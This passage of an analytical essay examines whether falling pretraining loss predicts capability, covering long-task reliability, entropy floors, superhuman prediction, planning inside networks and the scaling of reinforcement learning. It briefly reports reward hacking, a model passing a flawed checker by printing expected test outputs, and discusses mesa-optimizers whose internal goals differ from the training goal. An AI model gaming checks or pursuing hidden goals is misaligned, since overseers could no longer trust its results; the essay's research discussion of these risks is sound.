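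Grokking is a weaker guide to frontier models. It appears after a network has overfitted its training examples, whereas developers usually stop pretraining long before a model has memorised most of its text. Du and colleagues point out that a model might still have fitted one pattern, such as addition, while having much to learn about the rest. A model could therefore grok a single skill during pretraining, but the gradual rise in scores below a loss of 2.2 looks different from the jump to perfect scores in small networks.

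### How reliability compounds

Long tasks provide another route from small improvements to large ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), the argument starts with a model that completes each step of a task with probability p. If its errors are independent and it never corrects one, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The longest task it can complete with probability s is therefore about

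H = ln s ÷ ln p

The table gives this length for several levels of reliability.

| Success per step | Steps with a 50 per cent chance of success | Steps with a 90 per cent chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Each time the error rate halves, the possible length doubles. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete could grow exponentially while gains on short tests shrank. METR found at the time that this length was doubling every seven months.

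Compute still has diminishing returns under this formula. If the error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, then under the refit exponent, ten times the effective compute increases the feasible task length only 1.5 times, and a tenfold increase in length takes about 400,000 times the compute. The observed doubling of task length every seven months is a 3.3-fold increase each year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, most of that growth must have another source, such as better post-training or error rates that fall faster than the reducible loss.

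Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many short words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but even the best in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant success rate of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

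Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. The team replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more likely a model was to make another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained mistakes. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes.

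An error rate that rises during a task can remove most of the benefit shown in the table. Suppose the rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The model can then complete only 28 steps with at least even odds of success, compared with 69 at a constant 1 per cent. If the rate starts at 0.1 per cent but rises equally fast, the model can complete 36 steps instead of 693. Starting with a tenth of the error rate therefore lengthens tasks by less than a third, because most of the errors come from the later rise.

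A model can also complete longer tasks when its errors are not independent. If it makes all its mistakes on the tenth of its tasks that involve something it does not understand, it can complete the other nine tenths at any length, even if its average success rate per step is only 99 per cent. Correcting errors helps too. A model that makes an error on 1 per cent of its steps, but finds and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, can complete tasks as long as those a model with an error rate of 0.1 per cent can complete.

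Models that reasoned before answering did much better in the experiments. The reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 were no less accurate after a history full of errors. The team also asked models to add up as many numbers as possible in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the formula, that fivefold difference corresponds to success rates of about 99.99 and 99.95 per cent per step. Both systems had extensive post-training, so the result doesn't show how much of their reliability came from a lower pretraining loss. The task was also simple and artificial, and the next step was always clear. Real projects involve choices between plans, and an early misjudgement may make hundreds of correct steps useless.

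### Research mathematics at a loss of 0.76

In OpenAI's post, Jakub Pachocki writes that fluent conversation appeared at a loss of about 0.99, productive chain-of-thought reasoning at about 0.91, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76 then led to a series of groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

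Whether or not 0.76 is a true threshold, steady progress could produce a sudden series of successes in mathematics, because every step of a proof has to hold. If a proof has 200 steps and errors are independent, a model that gets 98 per cent of steps right completes it about 2 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and at 99.5 per cent, 37 per cent of the time. Researchers testing successive models on many such problems would see occasional successes become regular within one or two generations.

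The evidence that pretraining loss caused the change is much weaker. The public account links each ability to the loss of one model that had it. It does not include results on the same mathematical problems for a series of base models with slightly higher losses and the same post-training. thezvi accepts that lower loss was correlated with better mathematics, but asks how much of the correlation arose because everything was improving over time. Better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools could also have contributed to the results.

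OpenAI could separate these causes by taking base models with losses of, say, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76, giving them identical post-training, and testing them on the same problems with the same amount of compute. If only the last model solved the problems, its lower loss would be a good explanation. If all three did, better post-training or more compute per problem would be the likelier cause. Du and colleagues made a similar comparison with small models, but no one has published one for research mathematics.

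Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligence, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself writes that the levels were "not at all clear a priori". A threshold identified after the results are known will always fit them, so only new forecasts can test the idea. The forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to test because it names no ability. Almost any impressive result in that range could count as a success, and if nothing appeared, Pachocki could say that OpenAI had not tested for the right thing. Yudkowsky's objection is not reassuring, because if nobody can predict which abilities will appear, nobody can rule out dangerous ones.

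Pachocki's extrapolation also depends on the unknown floor. The fall from 0.76 to the middle of his range, 0.69, is about half as large as the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.60, each fall removes a little under half of the reducible loss that remained, so the next step might be comparable to the last. If the floor is 0.30, the earlier fall removed 25 per cent of it and the next would remove only 15 per cent. With the refit exponent, reaching 0.69 would take about 25 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.60 and about 2.5 times if it is 0.30. On Pachocki's reasoning, a high floor would therefore make the next step more significant, but that step would also take much more compute.

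### Progress at a fixed loss

If loss fully determined ability, two models with equal losses should be equally capable, regardless of release date. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Vladimir Ivanov, 2026) tested this on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusted for differences in tokenizer, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and its release date.

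At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best scores among open models of the reasoning era rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52 per cent as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, but it was fitted to only 19 models.

Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text, one from the web, one of code and one of miscellaneous material. All of it was written after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised it. The three losses agreed closely, so the choice of mixture made little difference to the result. Ivanov takes this as evidence against Toby Ord's worry that OpenAI's chart is misleading because it uses only code. This makes the worry less pressing for open models, but OpenAI could still have changed the share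 of code in its training data by more than the developers of open models did.

The other 48 per cent does not measure how much falling loss contributed. Release date stands for everything that improved over time, including post-training and training on answers from stronger models. Developers who produced better base models may also have been better at post-training, in which case the formula would attribute some of the effect of post-training to loss. A lower loss might also make post-training more productive, and a formula that adds the two effects would not capture this.

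It is also uncertain how much capability a point on the ECI represents. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. The size of a point depends on how Epoch AI's statistical model combines the tests. An ability that matters greatly for research could add a few points or many, based on which tests measure it.

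Ivanov left out the large model DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine. Simple changes to the method made little difference to the result. More drastic ones, such as using models from only one developer, could make more, but 52 per cent was within the margin of error every time. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress, since the other half would continue at a fixed loss. The slowdown could be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period when developers were free to lower their losses. Under a limit, they would have a strong reason to move researchers and computing power to other ways of raising scores.

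## What is left to learn from text, and whether it could exceed human ability

Even without such a limit, the pretraining loss can fall only as far as the floor. The loss divides exactly into two parts:

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

P is the true distribution of the next token given the text before it, and Q is the model's predicted distribution. H(P), the entropy of the text, is the loss of a predictor that gives every token its true probability, so it is the floor on the loss. D(P‖Q), the divergence of the model from the true distribution, is the reducible loss. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

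Suppose writers who begin a sentence with "She put the kettle on and made" continue with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. The entropy is 0.611. A model that gives each word a probability of 50 per cent has an average loss of 0.693, so its divergence is 0.082. Training can remove this divergence, but the average loss can't fall below 0.611 unless the model receives more information, such as an earlier sentence about an empty tea caddy.

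### Estimating the floor

In real text we see only the word the writer chose, not the 70 and 30 per cent probabilities. Researchers could estimate these by counting the continuations if the same context came up often, but a context of a hundred words is almost always unique.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) explain in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that a model's loss, which researchers can measure, is an upper bound on the entropy of text. Cagnetta and colleagues tightened this bound by training models on more and more text until the loss at short contexts levelled off. No comparable method gives a useful lower bound for ordinary writing, because that would require showing that no undiscovered pattern remains.

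Text can also look random when it has a simple source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret number into a long string of digits. Anyone who knows the secret number can work out every digit, but the digits look random to a predictor that doesn't know it and has realistic computing power. The lowest loss a real model can reach may therefore be higher than the entropy of the text.

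Researchers estimate the floor, the level that the loss approaches as compute grows, by fitting a curve to the losses of several models and extending it. Small errors in those losses can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose three runs, each with a hundred times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 0.900, 0.820 and 0.760. The second fall is three quarters of the first, and if every later fall is three quarters of the one before, the floor is 0.58. If the last run had reached 0.755, the estimated floor would be 0.47, and if it had reached 0.765, the estimate would be 0.64.

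Estimates of the entropy of English go back to 1951, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess a text letter by letter and arrived at 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a different curve, on which the entropy per letter approaches zero as the context grows. The next table compares these estimates with the floors of the fitted scaling laws, converted by assuming an average of 4.5 characters per token.

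| Estimate | Text | Floor, bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Printed English, letters and spaces only | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | DeepMind's training text | 0.54 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | DeepMind's training text | 0.58 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 web text | 0.60 |
| Hilberg | Shannon's data, extrapolated | 0 |

The three fitted floors agree less closely than they seem to. Besiroglu and colleagues' floor would be 0.66 at four characters per token and 0.52 at five. None of these figures applies to OpenAI's code, on which even GPT-3.5's loss per token was far below all three floors.

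### How the floor depends on context

Shannon thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues tested this with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. It also kept falling on Wikipedia articles, but on poetry it was much higher and seemed to level off. They could not tell whether this was a property of poems or a result of how little poetry the models had trained on.

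Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, tested longer contexts, using models of up to 70 billion parameters and documents of up to about 131,000 tokens. They measured the loss on short passages from 500 books and 500 scientific documents, giving the models more and more of the preceding text. The loss fell with each of twelve doublings of the context, with no sign of a plateau.

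However, the gain from each doubling of the context length was only 77 to 83 per cent of the gain from the one before, depending on the model and the kind of text. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings after a given one would together lower the loss by three to five times as much as that one did. Longer contexts would therefore lower the loss by a limited amount, and the size of the remaining loss would still be unknown.

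Some of this gain is simple, since a character's surname is easier to predict if it appeared fifty pages earlier. But the order of the earlier text also matters. When Lufkin and colleagues shuffled blocks of it, leaving the nearest block in place, the context became less useful even though it contained the same words.

A long context may also help a model work out what kind of text it is reading. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow fall in loss to gradually shrinking uncertainty about the grammar behind the text. Scheibner and colleagues consider a similar explanation, in which the context slowly reveals something like the topic. They calculate that the entropy remaining once the topic is known would have to be less than half a bit per character, which is below all three fitted floors in the table.

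Program code behaves differently from prose. In the code that Lufkin and colleagues tested, each doubling of the context improved prediction by about the same amount until the context reached roughly 1,000 bytes, after which the gains shrank. No single power law fitted the results. Since OpenAI's test text is code, the curves for books are little help in estimating how far OpenAI's loss can fall.

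More information could resolve some of the uncertainty that remains at a given context length. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) distinguishes this from uncertainty that nothing could resolve. If an email omits the date of a meeting, a model could look it up in a calendar, but no database contains the right ending for a poem. Formal proofs and arithmetic have neither kind of uncertainty, because the question fully determines whether an answer is correct. A high loss floor for ordinary writing therefore doesn't limit how good a model can become at mathematics.

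### Why prediction has no human ceiling

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a number followed by its two prime factors. To write the line "8051 = 83 × 97", someone picks two primes, multiplies them and puts the result first. To predict "83" after "8051 =", a model has to factor 8051. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes has a loss of 3.04 on "83", while one that can factor has a loss close to zero. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the result on existing computers.

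Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists report the results of an experiment after seeing them, but a perfect predictor would have to foresee them. An essay may take days to write, but the model has to predict each word immediately. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which errors they will make. She can play the part convincingly without being error-prone herself.

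In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern explains how training might produce such abilities. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers. A network could memorise the sums it sees most often, and early in training this is the easiest way to lower the loss. But memorising them all would take up much of its capacity, while a general procedure for addition handles every case. With enough varied examples, Gwern argues, the simplest model that predicts arithmetic accurately is one that does arithmetic. His main evidence was GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

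The argument shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that any particular network will improve that far, as commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. One compared the task to predicting the signals from a person's retina. Human ability doesn't limit how well that could be done either, yet people get by without doing it anywhere near perfectly. How far a learner improves depends on its resources and on how hard the next improvement is. Factoring the product of two very large primes, for example, would be rewarded but is almost certainly out of reach.

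### People against models at prediction

Models passed people at next-token prediction years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in passages of web text. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

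The comparison was somewhat unfair, because people are not used to text split into tokens. When the team counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. Models are also not quite trained to guess the most likely token, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. Each of 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and said how confident they were in each. The estimated human perplexity was worse than the small model's. This estimate is rough, because it rests on only 120 passages and some of the gap probably arose because people are bad at stating exact probabilities.

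These experiments show that a model can predict text better than people do and still be far worse at writing a coherent essay, as GPT-2 was. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones. Predicting web text also takes very broad knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models' advantage may come from this knowledge and that they could still be poor at planning.

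### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A stronger test is whether a model can outperform the people it learned from at their own task. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online chess games. Each model trained only on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The training included neither a view of the board nor instruction in the rules. The team rated the models by having each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

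The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when the team lowered the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable moves. At temperature τ, the model chooses a move with probability p in proportion to p^(1/τ). Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in some position, and the rest divide equally among four blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them plays the right move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 64 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 almost always.

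Lowering the temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of the players it learned from if every player is equally represented in every position, because its moves are an average of theirs. A majority vote can beat the best player if the players make different mistakes. Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions in each game, where an ordinary player might have blundered.

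The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its training games were less varied, and they found that stronger players' moves in common positions varied less. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most players make. The models' ratings are also not strictly comparable with the players', because the models were rated on games against a computer program and the players mostly on games against other people. Zhang and colleagues say that the method only removes errors, and that they have no evidence of a model finding ideas beyond those of a human expert.

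Lowering the temperature improved the model's play but raised its loss. In the example above, the loss on the players' actual moves rises from 1.505 at a temperature of 1 to 1.623 at 0.5, because the model then underestimates how often people blunder. Pretraining gave the model accurate knowledge of how people play, and this change after training let it use that knowledge to play better chess.

Voting is only one way for a model to surpass a group of teachers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising and describes two other ways, skill selection and skill generalisation. A model that answers medical questions like a doctor and legal questions like a lawyer is using skill selection, and can be more useful than either without knowing anything new. Skill generalisation would mean combining what different experts know to answer a question that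 none of them could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues studied all three with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial set of facts, and found that diverse training data helped. Superintelligence would depend mostly on generalisation, and experiments with simulated experts are weak evidence about how well models can generalise in this way.

### What a perfect predictor would write

Sceptics reply that a perfect predictor of human text would still produce human text. The Riemann hypothesis is a famous unsolved problem, so in existing writing the sentence "Here is a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis" introduces a flawed proof, a joke or fiction. If a base model were given that sentence, a real proof would be a poor prediction of what comes next, even if the model could find one. Adding "The year is 2050" to the prompt would make science fiction more likely. On this view,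 further pretraining eventually makes a model better at predicting what people write, including their errors, without bringing it closer to the truth.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a base model would give superhuman answers by default. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns what the network can work out internally. The chess models had enough information to play at a rating of about 1500 even while their default output imitated weaker players. Whether developers can draw out a hidden ability depends on post-training and on whether the ability exists. Low loss on human text gives little direct evidence of abilities that are seldom needed to predict that text.

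A model in pretraining is also limited to a fixed record. When several explanations fit the same observations, scientists usually run a new experiment to decide between them, which the model cannot do. If the published data on a disease are consistent with two causes, even a perfect reasoner may have to leave both open. The model could still find connections between papers that no one person has read together, so it may be able to make new discoveries from the existing record.

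Finzi and colleagues argue that a model can learn more than what went into producing its data. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. A predictor with unlimited computing power could apply the rules, but a more limited one does better by learning about the patterns that emerge, such as gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. The limited predictor has then learned something that was not written into the rules. Something similar could happen with human text, though they caution that structure learned this way doesn't necessarily help with any particular task.

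### What the last gains would teach

The remaining reducible loss may also consist largely of trivia. A model that already understands ordinary prose could lower its loss further by learning the names of minor footballers or one newspaper's rules on hyphens. Each such detail is rare, but together they are common enough that learning them all might make a model much better at predicting text while hardly improving its reasoning.

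Not all rare patterns are trivial, however. They include the key step of a difficult proof and the correct diagnosis of an unusual fault in a program. A developer could find out which kind of pattern recent models have been learning by sorting the tokens in a test text by what it takes to predict them, then comparing the fall in loss for each group. OpenAI has published only the average across all tokens. If most of its fall in 2026 occurred on the results of calculations and the fixes for bugs, Pachocki's view of loss as a measure of intelligence would look much stronger than if it occurred on names and formatting, which take little intelligence to predict.

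Some patterns may be valuable but too hard for a network to learn. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it predicts a token. Yudkowsky mentions this limit to show how demanding the task is, since a model must predict in one pass what a writer may have worked out over an afternoon, but the limit is equally a reason to expect models to fail at the task. If a calculation doesn't fit into a network's layers, the network can't tell the answer from noise, and its loss will level off above the entropy of the text. Developers can enlarge the network, but for problems like factoring, the required number of steps grows far faster than any plausible number of layers as the numbers get larger.

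### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun argues that the method itself is flawed, because a system that writes one token at a time will stray from a correct answer as its errors build up, and because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from seeing and acting in the physical world. He thinks a machine with human-level intelligence would need an internal model of the world that it could use to plan.

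The first part of this objection is weaker than it once was, because a model that corrects its mistakes can stay on course for much longer. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* distinguishes errors that build up while a model writes from a failure during training. When a model trains on a finished text, it always sees the correct earlier tokens, which can make the later ones too easy to predict. In a maze where only the first turn requires planning and every later step follows from the one before, a model can predict almost the whole solution by continuing the path already shown in the text. It gets a low loss but may never learn to choose the first turn.

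LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to assess. It matters a lot for robotics and laboratory work, but much less for mathematics and programming, where text and code contain nearly everything relevant. OpenAI's mathematical results are evidence against any claim that language models cannot do original intellectual work, though post-training may have contributed to those results.

### Networks that search

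More speculatively, training a network to predict might produce one that makes its own plans. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that "next-token predictor" describes what training rewards, which doesn't settle what happens inside the network. People could likewise be called predictors of their next sensation, yet they also make plans.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined this possibility in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Gradient descent searches for parameters that lower the loss. They asked when the resulting network would also search, by considering possible actions or plans, scoring them against an internal goal and choosing the best. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its goal might differ from the one it was trained on, because the training loss depends only on the network's output.

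They gave reasons to expect such networks in some conditions. A compact search procedure can handle a huge variety of situations, including ones that a list of stored responses would miss. Text also contains the work of people who plan, and looking several moves ahead helps to predict a grandmaster's next move. But search takes many steps, and a network with a fixed number of layers may do better with quick rules of thumb. The argument was theoretical, so it could not settle which consideration would matter more in a large language model.

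Researchers have since found some signs of looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents possible later moves and that these representations affect its choice of the next move. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse. When they suppressed the representation of one rhyme, the model wrote a line that led to another.

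Both results show more than reacting to the last few words, but neither shows a general-purpose planner. Leela learned from games it played against itself, guided by an explicit search, so its network is little evidence of what training on human text alone would produce. Claude is a language model, but it had also had post-training, and choosing a rhyme a line ahead is much less than comparing many plans. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues learned to distinguish winning positions from losing ones, which a planner would need to do, but the team did not show that the models searched.

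Low loss does not show whether a network has learned to search, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the network gives, not on how it computes them. Suppose two networks solve small mazes. One has learned rules that work for every maze up to ten squares across, and the other searches for a route. If the test text contains no larger mazes, both can have the same loss, but only the network that searches might solve a maze fifty squares across. A network can therefore reach low loss without search, at least on text where rules of thumb are good enough.

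The average loss doesn't rule out search either, because search that helped on very few tokens would barely change it. Researchers would have to look for search directly, by tracing computations inside base models or testing them on problems much larger than any in the training text. Finding it would show that a network can search, but not that its search goes far beyond what people can do. How far it goes would depend on how many steps the network can take and how well it judges the results.

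## How reinforcement learning adds ability that loss does not measure

Pretraining does not reward a network for finding a better answer than the writer did, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts the writer's words. Reinforcement learning scores the answer itself. It works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as a math problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests.

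### From attempts to new parameters

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem in a batch of 48 math problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before each solution. A checker scores each attempt, and the training program subtracts the average score for that problem to get the attempt's advantage. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on the size of each adjustment keeps training stable.

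Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The checker does not identify which steps led to the right answer, so every token of a right attempt becomes more probable, including those in useless digressions. Over many attempts this effect mostly cancels out, because the digressions also appear in wrong attempts, where they are made less probable.

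If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten gets at least one success in 81 per cent of groups of 16, but this falls to 1.6 per cent if it succeeds on one attempt in a thousand. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, which already solves some of the problems some of the time.

### What limits the score

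A checker for formal proofs accepts a correct proof even if no person has ever found it. A model's score is therefore limited by the tasks and the checker, not by the entropy of human text. Once a model reliably solves every problem in the collection, the advantages are all zero again and the developer needs harder problems. If the checker has a flaw, training strengthens any behaviour that exploits it. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs scores as well as one that works.

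Harder problems also tend to be harder to check. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters by reinforcement learning, without any solutions written by people. At first they checked answers with simple rules, but the rules became unreliable on harder problems, where a right answer can take several forms, so they switched to a second language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. This works only when a reference answer already exists, and a business plan or a novel has none.

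### Why the loss does not improve

Reinforcement learning shifts a model's probabilities away from matching how often people write each continuation and towards the continuations that succeed. As with the chess models at a low temperature, this can improve the model's answers while raising its loss on human-written text.

On ordinary text the effect could be far smaller, and practice at calculation might even improve the prediction of some tokens. Either way, the published losses are for base models, so later training does not change them.

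### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that the share of held-out problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as the compute spent on reinforcement learning grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the share approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The next table uses B = 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe.

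| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.33 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

Most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes within a roughly tenfold range of compute. Beyond that range, training the same model further on the same problems adds almost nothing. Returns diminish more slowly under a pretraining scaling law, where every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss.

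The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and 53,000 mathematical problems, 1,000 of which were kept out of training. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. For a larger model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

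These forecasts are good, but they extend a single run by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final pretraining loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer answers and a better formula for weighting the attempts also raised it, as did a larger model, which overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. Other choices mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling, such as how the program averaged the scores and whether the chips writing attempts had to wait for the chips doing the training.

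The division between changes that raise the ceiling and changes that affect speed is not firm. Dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling of a basic recipe. But when the team removed components from the finished recipe one at a time, most runs reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Each ceiling therefore applies to one combination of model, problems and method, not to reinforcement learning in general.

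A ceiling is also hard to detect early in a run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two runs, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the model trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

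### Ord's estimate and the replies

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use long reasoning well. A developer can then raise a model's score without further training by letting it reason for longer, which researchers call inference scaling. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord argues that most future gains from reinforcement learning will have to come from inference scaling, because the training itself scales badly.

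Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Calculating from the rounded percentages gives about 4,300 times, so the estimate could be off by a factor of a few.

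Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because they started from almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much of it raises the total cost by 9 per cent. If the two stages cost the same, it multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement equal to one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford. Longer reasoning, by contrast, costs the developer money each time someone uses the model.

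Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of the gains come from longer outputs but doubts Ord's factor of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better method can steepen the curve. Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor to 100.

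Epoch AI also argues that reasoning does not stay expensive for long. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

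*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds the objection that models use more tokens partly because they now do bigger jobs. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50. The cost has risen tenfold but is still 5 per cent of what a person would charge, so it could keep rising in this way without making AI uneconomic. Ord's worry applies when cost rises as a share of the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not raise that share, though its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

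The rapid progress of 2026 does not refute Ord's argument, because OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell steeply in the same months. A fair test would give the same base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and compare the resulting models at a fixed cost per task.

### Learning without human examples

The clearest cases of reinforcement learning surpassing human ability are in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating human games. In 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

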